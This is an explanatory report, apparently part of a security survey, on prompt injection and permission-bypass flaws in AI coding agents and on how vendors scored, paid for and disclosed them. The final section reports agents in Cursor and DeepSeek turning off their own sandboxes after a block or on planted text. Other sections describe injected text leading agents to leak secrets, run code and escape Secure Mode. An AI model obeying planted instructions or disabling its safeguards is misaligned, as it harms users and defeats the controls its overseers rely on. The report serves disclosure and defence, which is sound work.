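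SC Media's *Google fixes Gemini CLI flaws that risked silent data exfiltration* also reported the 2025 fix. The new version displayed the whole command and asked the user to approve any further programs it would run. Users could do little to check earlier sessions, because the logs Tracebit found recorded what the user had typed but apparently not what Gemini CLI had done.

Tracebit tried the attack on Codex and Claude Code and found neither vulnerable. A user later reported a similar fault in Claude Code as issue 28784.

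### Antigravity's known-issues list

Google launched Antigravity on 18 November 2025. Its terms of use warned of "certain security limitations", including data theft and unauthorised code execution, according to Dataconomy (2025). By 21 November, Google also had a page of known issues on its site for bug hunters. Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) quotes the page's two entries, both about prompt injection. Planted text could make the agent leak files from the user's computer in one case and run commands in the other.

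The entry on commands applied to only two of Antigravity's three settings for running them, Auto and Turbo. Under Auto, the default, the model decided which commands needed the user's approval. Under Turbo, commands ran without approval unless the user had put them on a deny list. Under Off, only commands on an allow list ran without approval, and Google asked anyone who found a way around that setting to "please file a report".

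A vendor that publishes a known-issues list admits that a flaw exists, which it does not do when it closes a report as Informative. The list also saves researchers from spending time on duplicates. The vendor doesn't commit to a date for a fix, and it usually doesn't pay people who report the flaw again. Google (2023) had already excluded issues it knew about from its AI rewards, and researchers could see from the list in advance where that rule would apply. Unlike an advisory, a known-issues entry may leave users with only a warning.

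A list can also discourage people from reporting flaws it doesn't cover. *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes how a hostile web page could lead the agent to collect passwords and send them out through Antigravity's browser agent. PromptArmor published this without first reporting it, because Google had indicated that it already knew about such risks. The list, as Mindgard quotes it, arguably covered the main agent's part in the attack but excluded the browser agent, whose part might have been eligible for a reward.

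The software developer Willison (2025) interpreted the scope the other way, describing the known issues as injections through the browser agent. If people who follow the subject closely disagree about what the list covers, some will probably not report flaws they find.

### Researchers' objections

Johann Rehberger, who had reported the Copilot settings flaw, objected that Google had shipped flaws it could have known about for months. Antigravity was based on Windsurf's code, which Google had licensed in a deal worth about $2.4 billion. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* says that Rehberger had reported several of the same flaws to Windsurf in May 2025. By his account, Google began documenting the problems publicly only after researchers started reporting them on launch day. He guessed that the launch had caught Google's security team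 off guard.

If Rehberger is right about the timing, some researchers may have reported flaws before the list existed and still received nothing. Google could fairly reply that it already knew about the flaws, but outsiders can't check this. Rehberger published within a week of the launch and left out the details an attacker would need.

Mindgard objected that its flaw wasn't on the list. A hostile project could make Antigravity change a settings file outside the project, and the attacker's code would then run every time the editor started, even after a reinstall. This worked with the command setting at Off and access to files outside the project disabled.

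Google received the report on 19 November and closed it two days later as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)". In the accompanying message, Google gave a different reason, that it already knew about the issue, and linked to the list. Mindgard replied that neither entry described its flaw, and Google reopened the report the same day. On 25 November, after Mindgard had published its account, Google passed the report to the product team. It said the flaw didn't seem severe enough for a reward, though a panel would still consider one. Mindgard had reported no final decision by 8 December.

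This was a permission bypass because the setting for files outside the project failed to stop the change, which it should have blocked regardless of what the model had read. Google therefore had no good reason to close the report based on the list. Mindgard argued that this wasn't prompt injection because the instructions came from a rules file that Antigravity is designed to follow. That argument is weak because a stranger had written the rules and the model followed them as if they came from the user.

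Mindgard also complained that on 25 November Google had widened the entry on data theft without telling it. The entry had covered only leaks through Markdown, a format for displaying text and images, and Google added tools and "other means". Mindgard's flaw still didn't fit, and the change may have had nothing to do with it. Rehberger had demonstrated a leak through a tool that fetches web pages, which only the new wording covered. Even so, researchers will find it hard to show later that a report was new if the vendor can change its list without notice.

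### Google's reasons and later wording

Google said it did not pay because its reward programme accepts only the first report of a flaw. It also said it was working on fixes. In a December 2025 statement to Fortune, quoted in Lazzaro's *AI coding tools exploded in 2025* (2025), Google described a "hybrid" defence that combines training its models to resist prompt injection with checking the actions an agent plans to take.

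No vendor has found a way to make a model reliably ignore planted instructions, so it was reasonable for Google not to promise a date for a fix. But Google could prevent some of the listed harms without solving that problem. For example, Antigravity could leak data by loading an image from an attacker's server, and Google could restrict which images the editor loads. Rehberger called the necessary changes "relatively simple bug fixes".

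Google still seems to have been using the same exception months later. *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (ndevtk, 2026), a write-up from March 2026, quotes Google's request for reports when automatic execution is off. In June, seven months after Antigravity's launch, Odson and Morris (2026) showed in *Faking the Pipeline* that it could still leak a key through an image. They noted that vendors had begun to treat this kind of data theft as expected behaviour.

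Antigravity did show an approval prompt in that test, but the model wrote the description of the action and left out both the command and the destination. A month earlier, Google had fixed approval prompts that Wiz found were naming the wrong file. Google could treat the newer case differently because the model had written the misleading text. Either prompt could mislead users about what they were approving.

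### The bypass of Secure Mode

Secure Mode, Antigravity's strictest setting, limits network access, blocks writes outside the project and runs all commands in a sandbox, according to CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google’s Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* (2026). The Hacker News (2026) calls it Strict Mode.

Dan Lisichkin, a researcher at Pillar Security, found that Antigravity's built-in file search tool didn't check its input properly, so planted text could make it run code. Secure Mode didn't prevent this, because Antigravity ran its built-in tools before it applied the restrictions on commands.

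Lisichkin (2026), in *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity*, gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 January | Pillar reported the flaw (CyberScoop has 6 January) |
| 24 January | Google accepted the report and filed an internal bug |
| 28 February | Google marked the flaw as fixed |
| 26 March | Google awarded a bounty |
| 20 April | Pillar published its account |

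The attack used prompt injection to run code on the user's computer, which is broadly what the known-issues entry described. But Lisichkin had tested it with automatic execution off and Secure Mode on, a configuration the entry didn't cover. Google could therefore accept the report without changing its position on injection.

The report also identified an ordinary programming fault. A search tool should treat its input as text to search for, whoever supplied it. Google could fix the fault without making the model better at spotting hostile text.

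### Does Google accept only failed controls?

One explanation for Google's decisions is that it fixes failures of a control it has described to users, but treats the model's weakness to injection as a condition of using the product. Six reports, including two from earlier sections, mostly fit:

| Report | Control that should have stopped the action | Google's response |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI ran an unapproved command (Tracebit) | Approval prompt | Fixed |
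| Antigravity wrote outside the project (Mindgard) | Setting that blocks such access | Closed, then reopened |
| Antigravity ran code in Secure Mode (Lisichkin) | Secure Mode | Fixed and paid a bounty |
| Antigravity named the wrong file (Wiz) | Approval prompt | Fixed |
| Antigravity leaked data through an image (Embrace The Red) | None | Known issue |
| Gemini CLI started a changed MCP server (Mindgard) | None after the first trust prompt | Won't fix |

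The explanation fits Google's later decisions better than its first ones. Google initially gave the Gemini CLI flaw its lowest severity rating and closed Mindgard's report, although a control had failed in both cases. Researchers who find a similar flaw would benefit from naming the setting that failed and from challenging the decision if Google closes the report.

Google might instead be accepting whatever its engineers can easily fix. That would also explain the search tool, but not the image leak, which looks easy to prevent and was still possible in June 2026.

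ndevtk also reported that, in Secure Mode, Antigravity's agent could change a project's editor settings without asking, so that code ran when the user next opened the project. Visual Studio Code asks before its agent edits such files, so the problem has a known remedy. This report would be a good test of the explanation, which implies that Google would accept it, but ndevtk doesn't give the outcome.

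Google doesn't dismiss every attack that uses injection, as its treatment of its other products shows. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes how text in an invitation could make Gemini copy a user's private meetings into a new event that the attacker might be able to read. Google addressed the flaw after Miggo reported it. The attack got around Calendar's privacy controls, so it fits the explanation if those controls count as a stated control.

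SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injection as out of scope for Google's AI reward programme, while heise online's *Google* reports that hidden injections qualify if they change the victim's account. Both reports can be right if Google pays for the harm an injection causes and not for showing that a model will follow planted text.

By that reasoning, stealing a user's files through Antigravity should have qualified too. Google excluded it because the flaw was already known, and said it was working on fixes. "Condition of the product" therefore overstates Google's stated position, although the label "Intended Behavior" suggests it. Google's labels also don't reliably show what it values. It paid ndevtk $500 for a report about misleading addresses in Gmail, although ndevtk lists that report as "WAI" (working as intended).

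Google also accepted reports of Antigravity flaws that involved no permission setting. In *The Space Race*, Magid and Kupchik (2026) found that the Mac version exposed the user's login token to other devices on the network. Google fixed this in January 2026 and paid a bounty but assigned no CVE. It left two of their other findings unfixed because it didn't think they crossed a security boundary. One of these required an attacker who could already run programs on the computer. Google therefore seems to judge reports by whether an attacker crossed a boundary that the product was supposed to maintain, and a permission setting is one kind of boundary.

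This approach helps people who keep the default settings the least. PromptArmor found that Antigravity recommended letting the agent decide when to ask for approval. Under that setting, a wrong decision by the model doesn't violate a firm guarantee, so it is harder to report as a vulnerability than the same action under Off or in Secure Mode.

The CVE Program's provision on surprising defaults might still justify a CVE for such a setting. One argument against a CVE is that Google disclosed the risk of unauthorised code execution in its terms of use and on its page for bug hunters. But the trust dialog Mindgard quotes warned only of data theft and data loss, and users who declined to trust a project couldn't use the agent.

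## Agents running unattended in software build pipelines

A build pipeline is a set of automated jobs that test, package and release software. On GitHub, a job can start automatically when someone opens an issue or proposes a code change. Some projects now give part of this work to an AI agent. For example, Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action can sort and label issues and review proposed changes, according to The Hacker News (2026).

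Most public projects accept issues from anyone, so the agent reads text from strangers. It also runs in a job that holds secrets, such as the key for the AI service and sometimes a token that lets the job change the project's code. It can often write somewhere public, such as in a comment on the issue. *My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026) uses Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for this combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out.

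When an agent runs unattended in a build pipeline, nobody is there to answer an approval prompt, so someone has to decide in advance which tools it may use without approval. *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, a set of notes on a conference talk, explains that Claude Code's action has two modes. In one, the project's maintainers write the instructions and choose the tools. In the other, a person mentions Claude in an issue and Anthropic's default list of tools applies.

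### What the missing user does to severity

A permission check that mistakes a dangerous command for a harmless one can do more harm in a pipeline than on a laptop. On a laptop, the attacker needs a programmer to open a hostile project and give the agent some work, and the flaw removes one prompt that the programmer might have approved anyway. In a pipeline, the attacker can start the agent by opening an issue, and can open another if the first attempt fails. An attacker who steals a token may be able to change code that thousands of people install.

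This has happened outside research. trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials* describes a February 2026 compromise at Cline, which makes a coding agent. Someone used a stolen publishing token to release a malicious version, which stayed up for about eight hours.

A flaw in Claude Code, CVE-2026-54316, shows how much the score depends on whether the scorer imagines a user. Claude Code approved requests to any address on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models. Planted text could use those requests to leak data without a prompt. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) has the rating from the CVE record, which GitHub issued, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* has two more:

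| Scorer | CVSS version | User interaction | Other conditions | Serious damage to | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 4.0 | Passive | Preconditions present | Confidentiality | 6.0, Medium |
| Red Hat (preliminary) | 3.1 | Required | High complexity | Confidentiality | 5.3, Medium |
| NVD | 3.1 | None | Low complexity | Confidentiality and integrity | 9.1, Critical |

Changing user interaction from required to none raises Red Hat's score only from 5.3 to 5.9. Lowering the attack complexity as well gives 7.5, and adding a loss of integrity gives NVD's 9.1. The integrity rating is hard to justify, because the record describes only a data leak. User interaction affects the score much more in CVSS 4.0. If GitHub had rated it as none and changed nothing else, its score would have been 8.2 (High) instead of 6.0.

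Both readings are reasonable, since Claude Code runs in both settings and the flaw has one CVE. But a project that lets strangers trigger the agent should treat the published severity score of 6.0 as too low.

### Novee's tests on the vendors' own projects

In July 2026, Elad Meged of the security company Novee published flaws in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports that he tested each agent on its vendor's own repositories, in its default configuration. For Gemini CLI, that was the setup Google recommended for pipelines that handle untrusted text. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, concludes from this that the vendors couldn't blame the flaws on user misconfiguration. Novee also counted more than 100 public repositories with similar configurations,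 according to SC Media.

All the attacks began with prompt injection, but Meged calls that "just the delivery mechanism". In his account, the flaws lay in the program around the model. One part of the program marked something as safe, and a later part relied on that label where it no longer held. For example, a command that only reads a file is harmless if the result stays on the machine, but it can expose a password if the next step publishes the result.

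### Anthropic's three rounds of fixes

Meged found three flaws in a row in Claude Code's action, each after Anthropic had fixed the one before. The notes on his talk put the whole exchange at about three months:

| Round | What went wrong | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A safety check passed a command that could start another program | Removed most shell commands from the default set-up |
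| 2 | Some commands approved as read-only could read files outside the project | Closed the channel through which the contents leaked |
| 3 | Claude Code approved every address on Hugging Face | Fixed it in version 2.1.163 and published CVE-2026-54316 |

Anthropic did not accept the second flaw at first. According to the notes, it replied that the behaviour fell outside its threat model and that the check was never meant as a security barrier, though it would be interested in hearing of a way to steal data. Meged then showed that the file access could expose a pipeline's secrets. Anthropic's first answer makes some sense for a laptop, where Claude Code can read many files anyway, but much less for a pipeline job that a stranger started.

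Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, says the CVE came only after multiple patches. The public record for the third flaw appeared on 23 June. The advisory, which GitLab copies, thanks Novee and says users on automatic updates already have the fix. Automatic updates may not help people who get Claude Code inside another product. Red Hat was shipping the affected version 2.1.138 with one of its developer tools and had no mitigation to recommend.

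### Google's advisory and its new defaults

Google published its advisory, GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g, on 24 April 2026. It covers two faults in Gemini CLI and has the maximum CVSS 3.1 score, 10.0. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces the text, in which Google explains what it changed and what the change would break:

| Control | Old behaviour | New behaviour | What broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folder trust | Unattended runs trusted the project folder automatically and loaded its settings | Someone must declare the folder trusted first | Pipelines that relied on automatic trust no longer load the project's settings |
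| List of allowed tools | In the mode that approves every action, permission for one shell command covered all of them | The detailed list applies in that mode too | Jobs that used commands not on the list may fail silently |

The faults affect Gemini CLI before version 0.39.1, one preview of version 0.40.0, and Google's GitHub action for running Gemini CLI before version 0.1.22. The action normally fetches the latest Gemini CLI, so most pipelines got the new behaviour automatically. Those set to use an older version have to be updated by hand. Google says the impact is limited to unattended use, but that every pipeline using the action is affected and its owner should review the settings.

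The 10.0 score assumes no user interaction. Requiring it would lower the score to 9.6, and also treating the attack as local, as scorers often do for a hostile project on a laptop, would lower it to 8.6. These scores are so close to the maximum that they show little of the difference between an unattended pipeline and a laptop.

Google credits both Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security, who had earlier found the bypass of Antigravity's Secure Mode. Lisichkin says that Meged found the flaw in folder trust and that he himself found the ignored tool list. According to the notes on Meged's talk, Meged also demonstrated a tool-list failure, so their findings probably overlapped.

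Lisichkin first reported the problem on 16 April, after leaking secrets from another Google project. The next day he traced the risky design to Google's example files and best-practice page, and Google switched off the affected jobs in several repositories. He found the same job in at least eight Google repositories besides Gemini CLI's. On 20 April he demonstrated how an attacker could go on to change Gemini CLI's code. Because he used a copy of the project and relaxed the model's instructions, the demonstration shows what an attacker could do after a successful injection, but not how often injections would succeed.

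According to SecurityWeek, the flaw had no CVE number even though it received the highest possible severity score. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* now lists it as CVE-2026-12537. Before it had that number, a company that tracks flaws only by CVE could have missed it.

The new trust rule is weak because a maintainer can satisfy it with a single setting. Google tells projects that handle only trusted contributions to turn that setting on, and tells everyone else to tighten the job first. Someone who just wants a broken pipeline to work again may skip the tightening. The risk then at least comes from a person's choice rather than a default that few people knew about. It is also less likely to qualify for a CVE, because the user made a documented change to the default.

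Google's documentation also leaves the current default somewhat unclear. As of August 2026, Google's *Trusted Folders* lists folder trust as off unless the user enables it. When it is on, an unattended run in an untrusted folder stops with an error. In the advisory, however, Google describes a requirement for unattended runs generally, and a milder result in which the project's settings fail to load. The page may be out of date, but a maintainer would do well to test which result occurs.

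Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access*, from August, follows an attack from a GitHub issue into a Google Cloud project. The attack relied partly on the tool-list fault and partly on an overly broad permission that Google's recommended set-up had created. Google replied that the project in the demonstration was a sandbox used only for sorting Gemini CLI's issues. That limits the harm to Google, but other companies may have followed the same instructions in projects that hold something valuable, and updating Gemini CLI wouldn't necessarily remove the permission.

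### OpenAI's split workflow

OpenAI's flaw was in a job that looked for duplicate issues in its own repository. The job ran Codex twice in the same folder. The first run read text written by an outsider and had few permissions, while the second had a GitHub token. The first run could leave an instruction file in the folder, which the second then followed as if it came from the project.

OpenAI split the work into two jobs that no longer share a folder, but accounts of the rest of its response differ. According to the notes on the talk, OpenAI also made the sandbox read-only and added the instructions file to the files that Codex protects. Underhill reports that OpenAI documented the file as untrusted input, and warns that other organisations with similar two-stage jobs may still be vulnerable. Those organisations would get any protection built into Codex through an update, but a warning would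 help only if they read it and redesigned their own jobs.

None of these accounts lists a CVE or severity score for the Codex flaw. It is also the least clear case of a permission bypass among Novee's findings. Gemini CLI ignored a list its user had written, and Claude Code skipped a prompt it should have shown. Codex, by contrast, wrote to a file its sandbox apparently allowed it to change, and the mistake was trusting that file afterwards.

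### Does a bounty for each bypass hide the larger problem?

Anthropic paid Meged bounties across the rounds, and he agrees that it should have. But he objects that a bounty pays for one specific bug, so a vendor can pay generously each time and still treat every finding as isolated. When the same researcher keeps breaking the same part of the design, he argues, another payment signals "we consider this closed" although the underlying exposure remains. He says each patch also showed him where to look next. He prefers Google's approach because Google called its change an "Update to the Trust Model", which identified the problem as a design flaw.

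Other researchers' reports support his account of the exposure. RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security had reported a flaw in the same Claude Code action in January. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* reports that Anthropic fixed the main fault within four days, scored the issues 7.8 and paid $4,800. In June, Microsoft (2026) published another way to reach a pipeline's secrets. Anthropic's action could remove them from the environment of shell commands, but its file-reading tool lacked the same protection. CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes a flaw in version 1.0.185 of the action, well after version 1.0.94, which contained the fixes for RyotaK's report. Anthropic scored this later flaw 7.5.

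There is still a good case for separate fixes. A vendor that can close a hole in four days shouldn't leave it open for months while redesigning the product. A redesign also breaks things, as Google's users found, and it is hard to plan one before seeing what several attacks have in common. Meged himself says that Anthropic's fixes "weren't inadequate or lazy". Each one closed the hole he had reported, in a pipeline that already ran dozens of checks.

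Anthropic may also have judged that the flaws had different causes, which was true at the level of code. Repeated payments would fit that view, since its May 2026 policy pays only once per underlying cause, unless the payments were made under earlier rules. Meged argues that the flaws share the assumption that something approved once stays safe wherever the program uses it later. He proposes checking again at the moment of use, which would mean changing many parts of an agent, not just the one in the latest report.

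In April, researchers led by Aonan Guan showed that agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub could leak keys from pipelines. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that Anthropic rated its case 9.4 (Critical), while Google paid $1,337. GitHub called its case a known "architectural limitation" and paid $500 after reopening the report. All three vendors paid, but none had assigned a CVE or published an advisory, according to highload.tech's *Дослідники легко зламали агентів, підключених до GitHub Actions. Компанії не афішують проблему*. The lack of advisories seems a bigger problem than the bounties, because users read advisories but rarely learn what a vendor paid a researcher. Guan said he knew that some users were still running a vulnerable version and might never find out.

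Google told users in its April advisory that the design was at fault, even though that advisory also came out of a reward programme that pays for individual bypasses. Anthropic could have done the same in its June advisory for CVE-2026-54316 by explaining that this was the third such flaw in its action and that unattended use made it more dangerous. Maintainers would then have had a reason to reconsider which secrets the agent can reach, as well as to install the update.

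## Advisories from other vendors, July to October 2026

Between 13 and 16 October 2026, five advisories appeared for coding tools from five makers. Each described a way for commands or programs to run without proper approval. The tools were Mistral Vibe, a terminal agent from the French AI company Mistral; Roo Code, an open-source extension for VS Code; Junie CLI, from the programming tools company JetBrains; ZCode, from the Chinese AI company Z.ai; and the Python edition of the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents.

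Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten*, gives these details:

| Product | What went wrong | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Vibe, CVE-2026-109429 | A hidden command could run along with an approved one | 8.8, High | Version 2.25.4, 12 September |
| Roo Code, CVE-2026-110202 | A forbidden command could get automatic approval | 8.8, High | None, because the project has ended |
| Junie CLI, CVE-2026-111091 | An untrusted project's MCP settings could run code | 7.8, High | Version 26.8.3 |
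| ZCode, CVE-2026-88755 | It connected to a project's MCP servers without asking | 7.8, High | None confirmed |
| Claude Agent SDK, CVE-2026-96620 | A false session ID could add settings that ran commands | Critical | Version 0.2.121, 17 July |

In Mistral Vibe and Roo Code, the approval check interpreted a command differently than the shell did, so it applied the user's rules to something other than what the shell ran. The Claude Agent SDK passed along a value meant only to name a session to resume, without checking that it did.

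ZCode had no such check to bypass. When a user opened a project, ZCode connected to every MCP server in the project's settings, starting any that were local programs. This is a permission bypass as defined here only if Z.ai had told users that ZCode would ask first. It is a serious flaw either way, since few people expect opening a folder to run a stranger's program. Cornelißen puts Junie CLI in the same group, but JetBrains published so little that it is hard to tell whether a trust check was missing or failed.

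Claude Code normally prompts the user before loading a project's MCP servers, but it can't do this in unattended runs or Agent SDK sessions, so it loads them without approval. Anthropic documents this exception, so it probably wouldn't get a CVE, but the effect on someone who runs an agent on a stranger's code is much the same as in ZCode.

### Why the easier attacks scored lower

ZCode's flaw scored one point lower than Roo Code's, even though it required less from the user. Opening the project was enough in ZCode, while the Roo Code flaw worked only if the user had turned on automatic approval of commands.

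The gap probably comes from the attack vector. In CVSS 3.1, rating such an attack as local instead of over a network lowers its score from 8.8 to 7.8. A hostile project can deliver either attack, so the different ratings reflect the scorers' choices more than the flaws. Under version 3.1, scorers should also assume that the product has whatever settings the attack needs. The attack on Roo Code works only when automatic approval is on, which protects everyone who left it off but doesn't lower the score.

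The Agent SDK flaw is rated Critical, although Security NEXT's *「Claude Agent SDK」に引数注入の脆弱性* (2026) explains that it affects only applications that accept session IDs from untrusted input. An application that creates and stores its own IDs was safe. Anthropic can't know how every customer uses the kit, and the CVSS guidance for software libraries is to assume a reasonable worst case. A developer can legitimately treat the flaw as harmless after checking how the application handles session IDs, and that check is a better basis for the decision than the score.

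### How long users waited to hear about a fix

Mistral published its advisory about a month after releasing its fix. Anthropic waited 91 days after fixing the Agent SDK to publish its advisory. Cursor's linked-file flaw entered the public record 84 days after Cursor fixed it.

Such a delay matters least when the product updates itself. Snowflake's bulletin *Improper Command Detection Logic Allows RCE in Cortex Code Command-Line Interface* describes a flaw in its coding agent that let commands run outside the sandbox. Snowflake told users that the fix would apply when they next launched the program and that they needn't do anything else. Amazon made a similar statement about Q Developer, quoted in ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools*.

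The case for waiting is weaker for the Agent SDK. Programmers build the kit into their own applications, and many keep a version that works until they have a reason to change it. An advisory would have given them a reason, but none came for three months. The kit's code is public, so an attacker could have spotted the change in July by comparing the old and new versions. Anyone who had updated since then was already protected, though no advisory had prompted them to update.

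Anomaly, the company behind the open-source agent OpenCode, fixed a flaw without issuing a CVE or an advisory. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) reports that Pillar Security told Anomaly privately at the end of August that a hostile MCP server could run code on a Windows user's computer during login. Anomaly replied a month later that malicious MCP servers were outside its threat model. It released the fix on 28 September in version 1.18.33, and users learned of the flaw from Pillar three weeks later.

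The threat model argument has some basis, because the user has to connect to the server. But agreeing to connect to an online service does not mean agreeing to let it run programs on your computer. Pillar's score of 9.8 is too high, because it leaves out the user's decision to connect. Including that would give 8.8.

Pillar warned that without a CVE, companies' security scanners won't flag an old copy of OpenCode. Anomaly could have published an advisory and still said that the attack was outside its threat model.

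### What a CVE means for a product nobody maintains

Roo Code's maintainers released their last version, 3.54.0, on 15 May 2026 and archived the project the next day. The extension still installs and runs. Researchers have gone on finding flaws in it, and at least four have received CVEs since:

| CVE | Published in 2026 | Control that failed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-63108 | 20 July | Lists of allowed and forbidden commands | 7.7 (CVSS 4.0), 8.8 (CVSS 3.x) |
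| CVE-2026-81835 | 27 August | Trust in MCP servers | 5.1 (CVSS 4.0) |
| CVE-2026-82537 | 8 September | Approval check for commands | 7.7 (CVSS 4.0) |
| CVE-2026-110202 | Mid-October | Approval check for commands | 8.8 |

The October flaw isn't necessarily worse than the others. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63108* (2026) lists the July flaw's scores under two versions of CVSS, and its score under the older version, 8.8, is the same as the October flaw's.

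A CVE normally leads to an update, but users of an abandoned product can only stop using it, or at least keep it away from anything valuable. NVD's *CVE-2026-63108 Detail* marks the July flaw "Unsupported When Assigned", meaning support had ended before the flaw got its identifier. That label matters more than the score. A company that deals with its highest-scoring flaws first might leave the one scored 5.1 for later, but all four need the same response, and waiting won't produce a fix.

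The security company VulnCheck did some of the work that a vendor would usually do. It assigned the identifier for the September flaw, according to Lutra Security's *Roo-Code 3.54.0 Auto-Approve Bypass via Shell Parser Word-Boundary Mismatch* (2026). VulnCheck's advisory of the same title gives the flaw the same ratings as Anthropic's advisories for several missing prompts in Claude Code, and therefore the same score of 7.7. VulnCheck gave an earlier flaw in Mistral Vibe a higher score of 8.6, in *Mistral Vibe < 2.23.3 Arbitrary Command Execution via git fsmonitor Hook*, mainly because it listed no preconditions for that attack.

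A record can also contain odd claims when no maintainer checks it. The one for the August flaw, copied in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81835* (2026), places the fault in a file whose name suggests that it was the researcher's demonstration server and not part of Roo Code. It also lists the affected versions as 3.51.1 and earlier, which could lead someone to install 3.54.0 and assume the flaw was fixed. Roo Code's former maintainers told the researcher that they no longer support the project and "don't encourage anyone to use it."

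INCIBE rates the August flaw Low, while OffSeq's *CVE-2026-81835* (2026) rates it Medium. Both labels are probably based on the same underlying ratings. Under CVSS 4.0, a flaw is scored as if attacks were already happening unless the scorer enters a lower threat level. Here the scorer recorded that only demonstration code existed, which lowers the score, but OffSeq shows the score without that reduction. OffSeq estimates a 0.3% chance that attackers will exploit the flaw within 30 days. As of late November, it still advised users to replace or isolate Roo Code.

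Cornelißen recommends moving to a maintained agent and mentions two that are related to Roo Code, Cline and Kilo Code. Roo Code began as a copy of Cline's code, and Kilo Code grew out of Roo Code. Because of this common origin, either could have the flaws in the table, even where a CVE names only Roo Code. Anyone who switches to one of them should check that its developers have dealt with those flaws.

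### One plugin flaw in four agents

In September 2026, Google left a flaw in Gemini CLI unfixed because it is retiring the product. The flaw, which the security company AIR named Plugin4Shell, also affected Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot. The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* presented flaws in these companies' agents as an immediate risk to businesses.

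Agents can install plugins, add-ons that often come from online marketplaces. A marketplace may "pin" a plugin to the exact version it reviewed. All four agents requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it, so someone who controlled the plugin's source could substitute different code. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so the substituted code could reach people who had installed the plugin months earlier, without any action on their part.

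AIR found the flaw in May and told the vendors in June. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) and IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* give the replies:

| Product | Response by publication on 17 September |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
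| GitHub Copilot | No fix; GitHub said its own site blocks the trick |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned; Google recommends moving to Antigravity |

GitHub's answer is partly convincing. The attack on Copilot requires a kind of name that GitHub's site refuses, so plugins hosted there are safe from it. The refusal also protects many Claude Code and Codex users, so AIR overstates the danger in describing everyone who installs marketplace plugins as exposed. But Copilot accepts plugins from other hosts, some of which allow such names, and GitHub can't fix those hosts. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the missing check as a single line, which makes three months without a fix hard to excuse.

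Existing copies of Gemini CLI will stay vulnerable under Google's position. Antigravity avoids the flaw because it has no pinning system, so users who switch to it still lack working pinning.

AIR reported that no customers of its plugin marketplace or plugin filter were affected. Selling these products gives it a commercial reason to stress the threat, but its earlier research suggests that the scenario is realistic. A test plugin it published reached more than 26,000 agents before its removal. AIR also found 925 hijacked skills (packages of instructions that agents load) in use by 134,000 agents.

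Anthropic and OpenAI fixed this flaw, although in February they had declined to treat a changed MCP server in a trusted project as a vulnerability. In both cases, someone swapped the code after approval. The responses are easier to reconcile if they depend on what each feature guarantees. The vendors hold that trusting a folder includes trusting its later contents, but a pin specifies one version and is useless if the agent accepts another.

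### Two reports a day apart

A vendor's promises don't fully explain how it responds to reports, because the same vendor can give different answers about the same feature. In July, Forever Security and Noma Security each reported that a local web page in Claude's desktop app could read files elsewhere on the computer. Anthropic declined Forever Security's report, filed on 23 July, and accepted Noma Security's, filed on 24 July, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026).

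Anthropic cited workspace trust when it declined Forever's report. Noma's attack also began with a stranger's project, so the same reasoning should have ruled it out. Noma may have presented its case better. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* reports that Noma showed a page could get past all three protections Anthropic had built around the preview, with no new permission prompt. Forever's attack needed the user to click a link, which may have made it look more like the user's choice. It may also be that two reviewers disagreed.

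After Anthropic closed Noma's first route to the files, Noma found another that relied on the same kind of background script as Forever's attack. Anthropic closed that route too, in version 1.30096.1 of the desktop app, and rated the flaw 8.7, which suggests that Forever's report deserved further review. Anthropic had scored the two deny-rule flaws 2.3, although they also exposed files that the agent should not have been able to read. However, Noma demonstrated sending the files to an attacker, which Terra Security's deny-rule test had not done.

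Forever tested built-in browsers in four other products. Microsoft also cited workspace trust when it declined the report on VS Code, and OpenAI hadn't answered the one on Codex, filed on 27 July. Neither product had a fix by 29 October. Forever's Gal Weizman objects that declining trust makes an agent unusable, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'". He concludes that the dialog provides no protection, which is too strong. It does protect users who already suspect a project, though it offers little protection to those who have a good reason to open one.

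Cursor never replied to Forever but fixed the flaw in three weeks. In the attack, a web page passed the agent a command hidden from the user, and the agent asked for approval. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the approved command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, though the page contained no instruction to do so. The attack didn't work every time. In September, The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026) reported a related problem, in which planted text could make DeepSeek's agent switch off its file sandbox without approval. The fix is in version 0.1.2-alpha.2 and later.

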